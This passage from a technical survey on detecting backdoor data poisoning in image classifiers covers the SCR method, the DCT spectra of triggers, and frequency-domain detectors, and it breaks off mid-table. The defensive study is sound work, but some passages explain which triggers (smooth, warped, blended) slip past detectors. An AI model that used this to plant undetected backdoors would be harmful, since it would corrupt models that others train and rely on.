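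A large residual alone is weak evidence. Mixtures of 30 references can vary in at most 29 directions, while a network has hundreds or thousands of features, so an ordinary bird in an unusual pose can also have a large residual.

Length is also an inefficient measure of a shared shift. Suppose the residuals of clean images have 512 independent entries, each with a variance of 1. Their lengths average about 22.6, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If the trigger adds a shift of length 6, the average length rises only to about 23.4, roughly one standard deviation, but the means of the clean and triggered groups are six standard deviations apart along the direction of the shift.

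### Finding a shared shift

To find that direction, SCR models the residuals in each class c as a mixture of two groups:

p(r) = (1 − π_c) N(r; 0, I) + π_c N(r; u_c, I)

N denotes a normal distribution. The first group has a mean of zero, while the second makes up a share π_c of the class and has a mean of u_c. An algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each image belongs to the second group and using those probabilities to update u_c and π_c.

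Clean classes can have shared shifts too. If many birds sit on garden feeders and none of the references does, for example, their residuals may point in a similar direction. SCR therefore compares the strength of the shift, U_c = ‖u_c‖/√d for d features, across classes:

Z_c = (U_c − median of U) / MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the classes' shift strengths (U) from their own median. A small minimum on the MAD prevents division by zero. SCR examines individual images only in classes with a Z_c above 10. If the median were 0.10 and the MAD 0.005, a class would need a shift strength above 0.15.

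In those classes, each image's score is its residual's component along the shift:

sᵢ = rᵢ · u_c / ‖u_c‖

Under the mixture model, the log of the odds that an image belongs to the shifted group is ‖u_c‖sᵢ plus a constant, so ranking by sᵢ is the same as ranking by those odds. To set the cutoff, SCR rebuilds each reference from the others and scores its residual in the same way. If m references have an average score s̄ and standard deviation σ̂, the cutoff is

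s̄ + t σ̂ √(1 + 1/m)

where t is the 99th percentile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For 30 references, this is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

### Results for SCR

Yang and colleagues tested SCR against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, using 30 clean references per class and averaging ten runs per setting. The table gives true positive rates followed by false positive rates. The SPECTRE baseline is "semi-oracle" because the researchers gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images.

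| Attack | SCR, CIFAR-10 | SPECTRE, CIFAR-10 | SCR, CIFAR-100 | SCR, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 98.2 / 1.0% | 94.8 / 0.1% | 99.4 / 0.5% | 100 / 0.1% |
| Blended (faint second picture) | 100 / 1.1% | 99.8 / 0.0% | 100 / 0.6% | 100 / 0.2% |
| BPP (coarser colours) | 100 / 0.6% | 98.0 / 0.0% | 100 / 0.3% | 100 / 0.1% |
| FTrojan (ripple from frequency coefficients) | 100 / 2.1% | 95.3 / 0.3% | 100 / 0.2% | 100 / 0.1% |
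| SSBA (faint pattern, different in each image) | 100 / 1.4% | 80.4 / 1.0% | 100 / 0.4% | 99.9 / 0.5% |
| Adap-Blend (features overlap with clean ones) | 98.6 / 3.6% | 83.4 / 0.2% | 99.8 / 0.6% | 98.7 / 0.3% |
| TaCT (affects only some source classes) | 99.8 / 5.9% | 91.8 / 0.2% | 100 / 1.0% | 100 / 0.6% |
| WaNet (warp) | 99.9 / 1.4% | 53.6 / 2.4% | 99.6 / 0.1% | 99.7 / 0.0% |
| BAAT (altered attribute of the object) | 100 / 2.4% | 97.0 / 0.0% | 100 / 0.1% | 100 / 0.3% |
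| COMBAT (generated pattern, correct labels) | 100 / 0.7% | 37.5 / 32.9% | not tested | not tested |
| LC (corner patches, correct labels) | 100 / 1.5% | 100 / 0.0% | not tested | not tested |
| SIG (sinusoid, correct labels) | 100 / 1.7% | 99.8 / 0.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Average | 99.7 / 2.0% | 86.0 / 3.1% | 99.9 / 0.4% | 99.8 / 0.2% |

SPECTRE did worst against COMBAT, which poisoned half of the target class. SPECTRE's average true positive rate was 65.6% on CIFAR-100 and 66.1% on Tiny ImageNet, but some of these figures overstate how well it worked. Poisoning 5% of CIFAR-100 adds about 2,500 images to a class of 500. The reported rates imply that SPECTRE flagged about 2,500 images from this class. It found 82 to 83% of the poison, while flagging that many images at random would have found about 83%. When most of a class is poisoned, a robust estimator has no clean majority to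 work from. SCR still found at least 99.4% of the poison in these cases, which is strong evidence for the value of trusted references.

SCR's false positive rates look low partly because they are calculated over clean images from every class. The average rate of 0.43% on CIFAR-100 is about 210 images. If those images all came from the target class, SCR discarded around 40% of that class's clean images. The same calculation gives about 20% on CIFAR-10 and 45% on Tiny ImageNet.

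The loss did relatively little damage after retraining. The average attack success rate fell to 0.54% on CIFAR-10, 0.08% on CIFAR-100 and 0.12% on Tiny ImageNet, and overall accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of a network trained on the original clean data. Accuracy on the target class was 2 to 4 points lower than after removing exactly the poisoned images. Removing the same number of images from each class at random left attack success rates of 60 to 94%.

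Yang and colleagues also replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| Version | True positive rate, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Subtract the average reference | 90.5% | 77.5% | 44.4% |
| Subtract the nearest reference | 18.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract the average of the five nearest | 80.1% | 88.4% | 65.6% |
| Score by residual size | 70.2% | 16.0% | 25.5% |

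Without the class screen, false positive rates were between 47% and 63%. The method fits each class's shift direction to the images under inspection, so even clean images tend to score higher along that direction than the separate references do. With the screen, SCR flagged nothing in the unpoisoned versions of the three data sets.

The comparison with other methods is less certain. SCAn failed to identify the target class in seven of the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks, but it had only 300 clean images, while Tang and colleagues used at least 1% of the training set, or at least 500 images here. The confusion training method of Qi and colleagues found none of the Adap-Blend images in this benchmark. It found 92.7% of them in their own test, which used 250 clean images and different attack settings.

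The benchmark includes only attacks with a success rate above 80%, so Yang and colleagues left out three attacks that did not reach that level on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. Weaker attacks may be harder to detect, and some could still succeed often enough to matter. The researchers also evaluate an attack designed specifically for SCR, but they report it separately from the averages above.

SCR also assumes a single target class. If an attacker targeted most of the classes, the median shift would reflect the poison, and perhaps no class would stand out. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

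### Obtaining clean references

In SCR's tests, detection was worse with very few references per class and mostly stopped improving at around 30. Other methods need more. When Qi and colleagues reduced their clean set from 2,000 images to 250, the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose from at most 3.5% to as much as 21.4%, although the method still found at least 84% of the poisoned images in every attack.

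A few poisoned images among the references can do more harm than a small reference set. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defences that rely on clean data. A single poisoned reference cut the frequency-based detector's true positive rate from 99.95% to 3.11%. For a method that repairs a trained network, eight poisoned images among 1,000 raised the attack success rate from 12.6% to 81.8%.

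SCR could fail in a similar way. A stamped image among the 30 references would let the mixture reproduce some of the trigger, which would shrink the residuals of the poisoned images. The stamped image would also widen the spread of the reference scores and raise the cutoff. If the other 29 references' scores averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the stamped image scored 6, the cutoff would rise from about 2.5 to 3.9.

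Zeng and colleagues try to select clean images automatically from the poisoned set. Their method divides the data so that a network trained on one part makes large errors on the other, because they expect poisoned images to follow a different distribution from clean ones. It selected only clean images under a wide range of attacks. Han and colleagues instead keep any poisoned images that an expert finds during verification and use them as examples of what to look for. They found that the distribution of verified clean images across classes mattered more than their number.

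## What a trigger looks like in the discrete cosine transform

A defender without clean references or a trained network can still examine each image's pixels with the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The DCT uses the same cosine waves for every image, so we can calculate in advance which coefficients a given trigger will change and by how much.

### Reading the heatmap

The formula given earlier is for type II, the usual version of the transform. In an N×N image, X(k₁, k₂) is the coefficient for the product of two cosine waves, one with k₁ half-waves down the image and the other with k₂ half-waves across it, so software can transform the columns first and then the rows. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) does this and displays the coefficients as a heatmap, with low frequencies at the top left and high frequencies at the bottom right.

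For an N×N image, the top left coefficient is N times the average brightness, or 16 for a 32×32 image with an average of 0.5. The top row holds the coefficients for patterns that are the same in every row of pixels, such as vertical stripes. The left column holds those for horizontal stripes, and the bottom right corner holds those for fine checks. Vertical stripes with four full cycles across the image contain eight half-waves, so they appear around column 8 of the top row.

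Heatmaps usually need a logarithmic colour scale, because the coefficients of a single photograph can range from 16 to less than 0.1. The choice of scale affects how strong a trigger looks. Zeng and colleagues cut off all values outside a narrow range in their heatmaps of face photographs to make the differences easier to see. The constants in their printed formula are also half as large in each direction, so it gives coefficients a quarter the size of those here, but the pattern is the same.

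### Why photographs have little energy at high frequencies

Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so the average power (squared coefficient size) falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency in full cycles per image. The coefficients therefore shrink roughly as 1/f.

The exponent of 2 fits scenes that contain detail at every scale. The number of waves with frequencies between f and 2f grows as f², so if each wave's power falls as 1/f², every doubling of frequency contains the same total energy. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) found a slope close to −2 in natural scenes over more than a tenfold range of frequencies.

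Estimates of the exponent for small images vary. *Image generation with shortest path diffusion* (Das, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2023) measured 2.1 for CIFAR-10 and 2.05 for ImageNet photographs at 64×64 pixels. *Flicker-DDPM* (Mao and Li, 2026) measured 2.70 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The exponents are not directly comparable because the two papers fitted different curves. The difference still matters at high frequencies. Between one and 16 cycles per image, power falls by a factor of about 340 with an exponent of 2.1 and about 1,800 with 2.7.

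The curve fitted by Das and colleagues gives a rough background level for pixel values from 0 to 1. The typical clean coefficient (root mean square) is about 2 at one cycle per image and about 0.09 in the highest-frequency quarter of the heatmap, where both k₁ and k₂ are at least 16. With the same level at one cycle, Mao and Li's steeper slope would lower the high-frequency value to about 0.045. A trigger coefficient of 0.3 would be lost in the background at the lowest frequencies but stand out clearly at the highest.

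These are averages over many photographs. A photograph of an aeroplane against an empty sky has far less fine detail than one of a bird among leaves, so the same trigger is easier to see in the aeroplane photograph's spectrum.

### The transform of a flat patch

Suppose a patch is s pixels wide and its first pixel is at position a. In one direction, leaving out the constants, its transform is the sum of cos[π(2n+1)k / 2N] over the pixel positions n from a to a+s−1. Multiplying each term by 2 sin(πk/2N) turns it into a difference of two sines:

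2 sin(πk/2N) cos[π(2n+1)k / 2N] = sin[π(n+1)k / N] − sin(πnk / N)

When the terms are added, everything cancels except the first and last sines. Their difference is again a product, which gives

S(k) = cos[πk(2a+s) / 2N] × sin(πks / 2N) / sin(πk / 2N)

At k = 0, the sum is s. For a patch of contrast h, the two-dimensional coefficient is h c(k₁)c(k₂)S₁(k₁)S₂(k₂), where S₁ uses the patch's height and vertical position, and S₂ uses its width and horizontal position. As before, c(0) = √(1/N) and c(k) = √(2/N) for every other k.

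For a patch of size s, the ratio of sines starts near s and first reaches zero at k = 2N/s. In a 32-pixel image, this is 16 for a 4-pixel patch and 8 for an 8-pixel patch. For a 3-pixel patch, the zero falls between 21 and 22. For a single pixel, the ratio is always 1. Small patches therefore spread over a wider range of frequencies than large ones. Beyond the first zero, the ratio continues to oscillate because the patch has sharp edges.

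The cosine in front depends on the patch's centre, which is at a + s/2, and can add zeros of its own. For a patch that touches the edge of the image, the whole expression simplifies, apart from its sign, to

sin(πks / N) / [2 sin(πk / 2N)]

For a patch at the edge of the image, the first zero is at N/s, which is 8 for the 4-pixel patch instead of 16. The DCT treats the image as if its mirror image continued beyond each edge, so the patch joins its reflection and behaves like a patch twice as wide.

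The white square in the running example touches two edges. With a contrast of 0.5, its largest coefficient is 0.27, at (1, 1). Moving the square almost to the centre reduces that coefficient to less than 0.001, because the broadest waves cross zero there.

### Mirror images

A heatmap of magnitudes omits the signs of the coefficients, and some of the information about position is lost with them. A patch at the left edge has a = 0, and one at the right edge has a = N−s. The position factor for the right edge is

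cos[πk(2N−s) / 2N] = (−1)ᵏ cos(πks / 2N)

The factor for the right edge differs from the factor for the left edge only in the sign of the odd-numbered coefficients. This is also true of the top and bottom edges, so a square has the same DCT magnitudes in all four corners.

Flipping any image has this effect. *RGB no more* (2022) and *Tile Compression and Embeddings for Multi-Label Classification in GeoLifeCLEF 2024* (2024) use it to flip training images by changing signs, without converting them back to pixels. A patch away from the centre lines therefore has three other positions that give the same magnitudes. If the top left pixel of a 3×3 square is at row 5 and column 10, counting from 0, the other positions start at row 24 and column 10, row 5 and column 19, and row 24 and column 19.

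The trigger's coefficients add to the photograph's, and each coefficient grows or shrinks depending on whether the two signs agree. If the photographs' signs are unrelated to the trigger's, these effects cancel when the defender averages power over many images, and the trigger's effect on the average depends only on the magnitude of its coefficients.

Averaging the coefficients with their signs avoids the problem. Since the DCT is linear, the result is the transform of the class's average image, and a fixed white square in the bottom right corner gives different coefficients from one in the top left. However, random flips during training do not change the magnitudes, which is a practical advantage of using them.

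### Fourier magnitudes and moving patches

The discrete Fourier transform uses both sines and cosines and gives each frequency a magnitude and a phase. If the contents of an image move by d pixels, and whatever leaves one side re-enters on the other, the coefficient at frequency f changes by a factor of

exp(−2πi f d / N)

This factor has magnitude 1, so only the phase changes. A patch of width s has the Fourier magnitude |sin(πfs/N) / sin(πf/N)| wherever it is in the image.

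DCT magnitudes preserve a patch's position up to reflection, while Fourier magnitudes discard it completely. Fourier magnitudes are therefore better for detecting a patch whose position varies between images, because every copy adds power to the same frequencies in the same proportions. Such a patch almost disappears from the class's average image.

The invariance applies only to the patch's own spectrum. In a stamped photograph, the combined magnitude also depends on the phases of the underlying picture, and the patch's position determines which pixels it replaces.

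Fourier magnitudes also have a more complicated background, because the transform treats opposite edges of the image as neighbours. A photograph with bright sky at the top and dark ground at the bottom therefore gains a sharp, false horizontal edge, which adds high-frequency energy. The DCT treats the image as mirrored at its edges, which avoids this jump in brightness and is one reason compression software uses it instead.

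### The same energy, spread out or concentrated

The 3×3 square has the same energy as a single DCT wave with a coefficient of 1.5. If the wave varies both horizontally and vertically, it changes each pixel by at most 0.094, which is less than a fifth of the square's contrast.

The table compares several patterns in a 32×32 image. The squares and the pixel have a contrast of 0.5. The last column gives the typical coefficient in the highest-frequency quarter, where the clean background is about 0.045 to 0.09.

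| Pattern | Energy | Largest coefficient | Typical size in the highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 square in a corner | 2.25 | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| 8×8 square in a corner | 16 | 1.6 | 0.005 |
| One pixel near the centre | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.047 | 2.25 | about 0.15 | 0.047 |
| One cosine pattern | 2.25 | 1.5 | one coefficient of 1.5 if its frequency lies there |

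A flat square has little energy in the highest-frequency quarter of the coefficients. The 3×3 square has 79% of its energy in the 64 lowest-frequency coefficients and less than 0.4% in the 256 highest. Enlarging it to 8×8 pixels adds a lot of energy but almost none at these high frequencies, because the middle of the square is flat. The single pixel has a ninth of the 3×3 square's total energy but more energy in the 256 highest-frequency coefficients.

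A defender should therefore check the top row and left column of the heatmap as well as the bottom right corner, because the square's straight sides produce coefficients at low frequency in one direction and high frequency in the other. The square stands out most at roughly (1, 27). Its coefficient there is 0.047, about half the clean background of about 0.1 given by the fit of Das and colleagues.

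Many weak coefficients can together provide strong evidence, though. Suppose a defender knew the square's exact pattern and combined all 1,024 coefficients, giving less weight to those that vary more in clean images. If the clean coefficients were independent and Gaussian, with the power given by that fit, the square would shift the combined score by about five standard deviations, compared with about two for an unweighted match against raw pixels. Five is optimistic because real coefficients take extreme values more often than Gaussian ones and a defender does not know the pattern.

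A concentrated trigger does not require this kind of combination, but its visibility depends on its frequency. A coefficient of 1.5 is about 17 times the background in the highest quarter and four times the background at four cycles per image. At one cycle per image, it is smaller than an ordinary photograph's coefficient.

The energy of a striped trigger can spread over several DCT coefficients. One of the triggers in *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* blends each image with four cycles of a sine wave, with a weight of 0.2. Four cycles are eight half-waves, the same number as in the DCT's column 8 cosine, but the sine starts at a different point in its cycle. The DCT therefore puts about 40% of the sine's energy in column 7, 15% in column 8 and 30% in column 9, while the Fourier transform puts all of it at one frequency. The largest DCT coefficient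 is still about 2.9, against a background of about 0.4.

### Single pixels, blended pictures and warps

Li, Zong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* that changing one pixel changes every DCT coefficient. The one-pixel trigger in *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* sets a pixel at the centre to maximum brightness. Low-frequency waves with an odd number of half-waves are close to zero at the centre, and those with an even number are close to a peak or trough, so the low-frequency coefficients alternate between weak and strong. This pattern would be hard to see in a photograph because, for a contrast of 0.5, no coefficient is larger than about 0.03, which is well below the background of most photographs.

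Unlike stamping, blending changes every pixel and weakens the original photograph. Blending a picture y into a photograph x with weight α gives (1−α)x + αy. This multiplies the DCT coefficients of x by 1−α and adds α times those of y.

If both pictures are ordinary photographs with the same average power P at some frequency, and their signs are unrelated, the blend has an average power of

[(1−α)² + α²] P

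With α = 0.2, this is 0.68P, so the blend has less high-frequency power than the original photographs. A fixed picture y increases the average only if its power is more than (2−α)/α times the photographs' average, which is nine times for α = 0.2. A cartoon with hard black outlines could meet that condition at some frequencies, but a typical landscape would not.

A random noise picture has no smooth areas, and if its pixels are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, blending it at a weight of 0.2 adds a typical coefficient of about 0.058 at every frequency except zero. Blending also weakens the photograph's own detail. With the clean background of 0.09, this loss nearly cancels the noise's contribution, and the typical coefficient in the highest quarter rises by only about 3%. With the lower background of 0.045, it rises by about half. The same noise is therefore much easier to detect in soft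 photographs than in sharp ones.

A warp has no fixed spectrum because it moves the photograph's own content, which differs from image to image. Where it shifts a small region almost uniformly, it mostly changes the phases of that region's waves and barely changes their amplitudes.

The warp can also reduce high-frequency power. When content moves by a fraction of a pixel, software has to estimate values between pixels, often by taking a weighted average of neighbours. With this method, a half-pixel shift averages two adjacent pixels and multiplies a wave with k half-waves by cos(πk/2N). The wave keeps 71% of its amplitude at k = 16 and only 5% at k = 31. A quarter-pixel shift roughly halves the amplitude of the finest waves. A defender who looks only for excess high-frequency energy would miss a warp that makes images slightly too smooth. The amount of smoothing depends on the interpolation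 method, and many clean photographs are just as soft.

### Why common triggers raise high frequencies

Zeng and colleagues compared the average DCT spectra of clean and triggered images. They used 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces, and repeated the comparison on German and Chinese traffic signs. The triggers included white squares, watermarks, a blended cartoon, faint optimised perturbations and artificial facial features. All of them left strong high-frequency components.

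The first is local patching. Representing a small patch takes a wide range of frequencies, and because the DCT is linear, these are added to the photograph's own. The formula for a flat patch supports this explanation, but the effect need not be strongest at the very highest frequencies. A patch of alternating black and white pixels would add more at those frequencies than a plain white square.

*A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) compared clean images with copies that had a block of pixels stamped on them, and found the largest difference in the seventh frequency band. That comparison measures the block's own energy, but a defender without the clean images has to distinguish it from the photograph's energy in the same band. The band with the largest difference may therefore not be the best one to examine.

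The second cause is a trigger that covers much or all of the image. A watermark is unrelated to the picture beneath it, so its outlines interrupt areas that would otherwise be smooth. Some faint perturbations consist mainly of fine detail. Zeng and colleagues also argue that blending two unrelated images increases the variation between neighbouring pixels, but the power calculation for blended photographs suggests that blending is not enough by itself. The hard outlines of their trigger, a Hello Kitty cartoon, are a likelier source of the extra energy.

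The third cause is image generators, which produced the artificial facial features. Many generators start with a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in stages. Copying each value into a 2×2 block, for instance, creates small steps that later layers may not remove completely. These traces may reveal that a generator produced part of an image, but they are not specific to backdoors, because generated images without a trigger could have them too.

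The averages also show the triggers under favourable conditions, since every image in the triggered groups carried the trigger. In the running example, only one bird image in 21 does. The white square would therefore raise the class's average power by only about 1%, even at the coefficient where it stands out most. That is less than the standard error of an average over 5,250 images, which is about 2% for Gaussian coefficients. Averaging a whole class's magnitudes is thus a poor way to find a small patch at a low poisoning rate.

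Many of these triggers leave high-frequency traces, but a backdoor can work without them. Zeng and colleagues also tested a smooth trigger, and the images carrying it had an average spectrum similar to that of natural images.

### Image size and resizing

The same patch typically produces smaller coefficients in a larger image. A 3×3 square with a contrast of 0.5 has an energy of 2.25 in both a 32×32 and a 224×224 image, but the larger image spreads that energy over 49 times as many coefficients, so their typical size falls from 0.047 to 0.0067. If the patch grows in proportion to the image, its energy grows with its area and the typical size stays the same.

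Zeng and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier separated triggered from clean face images more easily as image width increased from 32 to 224 pixels, with satisfactory results above 160. They attribute this to larger images having more high-frequency coefficients. That can't be the whole explanation for a patch of fixed size, because the patch's energy does not increase with the number of coefficients. Large photographs may also have less detail at the scale of single pixels because of lens blur, earlier enlargement or compression. This would reduce the photograph's own high-frequency energy and make sharp triggers easier to detect.

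Enlarging a photograph creates new pixels but little new detail. *RGB no more* gives an approximate rule for enlarging an N×N image by a factor of L in one direction and M in the other:

X_new(k₁, k₂) ≈ √(LM) X(k₁, k₂) if both k₁ and k₂ are below N, and 0 otherwise

Enlarging a 32×32 image to 64×64 roughly doubles the values of its 1,024 coefficients and adds 3,072 new coefficients close to zero. If the attacker stamps a sharp patch on the enlarged image, the patch's high-frequency content shows up in these new coefficients. Rounding to 256 brightness levels adds noise of about 0.001 per coefficient, so even a trigger coefficient of 0.01 could be visible. A patch stamped before enlargement adds almost nothing to them, because enlarging smooths it along with the photograph.

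Shrinking an image has the opposite effect. Software usually averages neighbouring pixels, which removes the highest frequencies. When a 224×224 image shrinks to 32×32, each new pixel represents a 7×7 area. Averaging reduces the contrast of a 3×3 square inside one of those areas from 0.5 to about 0.09. A defender who shrinks all the images to save computing time may therefore erase the evidence, so it is better to screen files at their stored size.

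### JPEG compression

JPEG applies the DCT to 8×8 blocks instead of the whole image. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes the steps. The encoder separates brightness from colour, divides each channel into blocks and computes 64 coefficients per block. It then divides each coefficient by a number from a quantisation table and rounds the result. The table has larger divisors for high frequencies, where people notice errors less, so many of those coefficients become zero.

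The white square in the running example fits in the corner of one such block. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, its coefficients in that block are about 179 at (1, 1) and about 7 at (7, 7). JPEG compression with the standard's example table divides the first by 12 and the second by 99. If the rest of the block were plain, the first would change very little and the second would round to zero. The square would therefore lose some sharpness but remain in the image.

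Fine, faint patterns are more vulnerable to JPEG compression and resizing. Li and colleagues note that both can weaken the small perturbations people add to photographs to prevent image generators from imitating them. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports tests in which strong compression suppressed a high-frequency trigger, but a lower-frequency version survived milder compression.

Compression also leaves slight jumps in brightness between blocks. These jumps repeat every eight pixels, so they can add energy around frequencies 8, 16 and 24 in the DCT of a whole 32×32 image. A defender could mistake them for a periodic trigger, especially if only some of the images in a class had been compressed.

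How clearly a trigger shows up also depends on whether it was added before or after compression. If the attacker adds it before, compression weakens it along with the photograph's fine detail. If the photograph was already compressed, many of its high frequencies are missing, so a sharp trigger stands out more, and saving the result without further compression preserves that contrast. The same patch can therefore be obvious in one file and hard to find in another, even when the two images look alike.

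## Detectors trained on frequency spectra

Clean photographs differ so much in sharpness that no fixed limit on high-frequency energy suits all of them. A defender can instead train a classifier to distinguish clean spectra from altered ones, but training requires examples of both, and the defender does not know the trigger.

In 2021, Zeng and colleagues made substitutes for images with real triggers by randomly altering clean images in ways that resemble triggers in general, without copying any particular one. They then trained a network to distinguish the frequency spectra of the altered images from those of the originals.

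### Training on stand-in triggers

The method has four steps:

1. Collect clean images and make a copy of each.
2. Alter the copies at random with five kinds of change: a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, Gaussian noise, a shadow, or another photograph blended in at a low weight. The rectangles and shadows vary in size or shape and in position.
3. Compute the DCT of the originals and the copies.
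4. Train a network to classify each spectrum as clean or altered.

For CIFAR-10, this gave 50,000 clean and 50,000 altered images. The detector scores each image separately, without using its label or a network trained on the suspect data. Its ability to detect a poisoned image therefore doesn't depend on how many others are poisoned, while spectral signatures and SPECTRE need enough poisoned images to form a visible group.

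The requirement for clean images is harder to meet. The 50,000 clean images are the entire CIFAR-10 training set, which the defender in the running example does not trust, so the defender would have to train the detector on other images.

Zeng and colleagues describe the detector as needing no prior knowledge of the trigger. None of the triggers in their tests appeared in the training data, but the five image changes that stood in for triggers during training come from the same broad families. A random white rectangle resembles a white square, and a random blend resembles a blended cartoon. None of the five changes resembles a warp.

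### Detection rates and false positives

Zeng and colleagues tested the detector on equal numbers of clean and triggered images. The table shows the true positive rate for each trigger, with the false positive rate in the last row.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | PubFig |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 90.5% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Watermark | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Optimised square | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
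| Natural picture | 99.6% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Blended cartoon | 96.3% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Faint perturbation | 99.99% | 100% | not tested |
| Perturbation of a few pixels | 100% | 99.9% | not tested |
| Generated facial features | not tested | not tested | 100% |
| False positive rate (derived) | 2.3% | 12% | 1.4% |

The average true positive rate over the 20 combinations is 98.5%, the paper's headline figure. The paper does not list false positive rates, but they follow from the accuracies. With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, the accuracy A is the average of the true positive rate T and the share of clean images that pass, 1 − F. The false positive rate is therefore

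F = 1 + T − 2A

For the white square on CIFAR-10, T is 0.905 and A is 0.941, so F is 0.023. F is the same for the other six triggers, as expected if the clean half of the test did not change. On PubFig, the accuracy for generated facial features implies that the detector flagged 12% of clean faces, compared with about 1.4% in the other PubFig tests. The paper does not explain the difference.

At a false-positive rate of 2.3%, the detector would wrongly flag about 1,150 of the 50,000 clean images in the running example, far more than the 250 stamped aeroplanes. On GTSRB, it would discard nearly an eighth of the clean traffic signs.

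These tests also used triggered test images rather than poisoned training images. Tajalli and colleagues found that some attacks change the training images less than they change the test images. For those attacks, a detector's results on triggered test images would overstate how well it screens a training set.

### The same task in pixels

As a control, Zeng and colleagues trained detectors on the images themselves, without the DCT. On CIFAR-10, the pixel version flagged 72% of the images with watermarks, 31% of those with blended cartoons, and only 1.4% of those with white squares, compared with 1.9% of clean images. On PubFig, it flagged between 68% and 92% of the triggered faces but also about 67% of the clean ones.

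The DCT clearly made the task easier for these networks. It cannot have added information, because it is only a rotation. A linear classifier scores an image as w · x, where w is a list of weights, and for any orthogonal transform D

w · x = (Dw) · (Dx)

Every linear rule on signed DCT coefficients therefore has an exact equivalent in pixels. The PubFig frequency detector was linear, so if the pixel version was also linear and the coefficients kept their signs, the whole gap between them came from training. That is plausible because the training algorithm, Adam, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. These separate adjustments may work better in a basis where the inputs are nearly independent and the rare, weak signals have their own inputs.

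The failure on white squares is also odd because the pixel network was trained on thousands of white rectangles, and a small convolutional network should be able to recognise one. It may have learned to recognise only the sizes in its training data. So the control shows that detectors generalised better from these stand-ins when they used spectra, but not that pixels are unsuitable for detecting patches.

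### How large a network the task needs

The linear detector for PubFig has one weight per coefficient for each of its two outputs. It worked well on faces 224 pixels wide. For the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues tried eight networks. The table shows six of them, with false positive rates derived as before.

| Network | Parameters | White squares found | Few-pixel triggers found | False positive rate |
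|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6,146 | 28% | 50% | 21% |
| One hidden layer | 393,602 | 22% | 24% | 12% |
| Three convolutional layers, up to 32 filters | 10,214 | 73% | 47% | 5.6% |
| Three convolutional layers, up to 128 filters | 109,718 | 75% | 98% | 2.9% |
| Five convolutional layers | 278,870 | 77% | 83% | 2.8% |
| Six convolutional layers | 292,002 | 90.5% | 100% | 2.3% |

Every network, including the linear one, detected at least 99% of the watermarks, optimised squares, natural pictures and faint perturbations. The networks differed in how well they detected small, localised triggers. This fits the earlier calculation for a 3×3 square, whose energy is spread over so many frequencies that no single coefficient is enough to detect it. A convolutional layer can combine neighbouring frequencies and respond to their joint pattern.

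The number of parameters is a poor predictor of detection rate. The network with one hidden layer has the most parameters in the table but detected the fewest white squares. Detection of the few-pixel trigger fell from 98% to 83% as the number of convolutional layers rose from three to five, then reached 100% with six. Changes this large suggest that chance in training affects the results, and the table gives only one result per network.

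Zeng and colleagues chose the six-layer network because it was the first to score above 90% on every trigger in this comparison, and they report the same scores as the detector's CIFAR-10 results. A defender facing an unknown trigger could not choose a network this way, so the CIFAR-10 scores are probably somewhat too high.

### Moving a detector to other images

A defender without trusted images from the suspect data set can train the detector on a different one. When Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 detector to GTSRB, it flagged about 63% of the clean traffic signs. The detector had learned how much fine detail is normal in CIFAR-10, and traffic signs have hard printed edges. With so many false positives, a high true positive rate means little, since a detector that flagged every image would also find every poisoned one.

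To adapt the detector, Zeng and colleagues took 100 clean images from the new data set, made an altered copy of each, and continued training on these 200 examples. Accuracy on GTSRB improved for most triggers with only a small loss in detection, but detection of the blended cartoon collapsed. They attribute this to the large difference between the two data sets. Blending may also be the first trigger to suffer because it adds little high-frequency power and can even reduce it. Once the detector has learned to classify images with the sharp edges of traffic signs as clean, it may no longer flag a blended picture.

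The results for a third data set, Chinese traffic signs, are more complete. The table lists the false positive rate and the average true positive rate over five triggers, before and after tuning on 100 clean Chinese signs.

| Detector trained on | False positives before | False positives after | True positives before | True positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 71% | 33% | 93% | 97% |
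| CIFAR-10 | 76% | 25% | 96% | 93% |
| Both | 61% | 29% | 94% | 97% |

Tuning reduced the false alarms by more than half, but all three detectors still flagged at least a quarter of the clean signs. The blended cartoon did not make performance collapse this time. Even the German signs, which were the closest match in subject, were a poor substitute for images from the same source.

The evidence is mixed for Zeng and colleagues' suggestion that detectors trained on larger data sets transfer better. They see the combined detector as confirmation, and combining the two data sets did reduce false positives before tuning. After tuning, however, the CIFAR-10 detector had fewer false positives than the combined one, and the GTSRB detector found as many triggers as the combined one.

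The 100 images also have to be clean, because a single poisoned image among the references was enough to ruin a frequency-based detector in the *META-SIFT* tests.

### An independent test

Qi and colleagues ran the 2021 detector on poisoned training sets, which is closer to the defender's real task. They then removed the flagged images and trained a new network. The table shows the share of poisoned images that the detector found and the attack success rate before and after removal.

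| Trigger | Found, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Found, GTSRB | Attack success, GTSRB |
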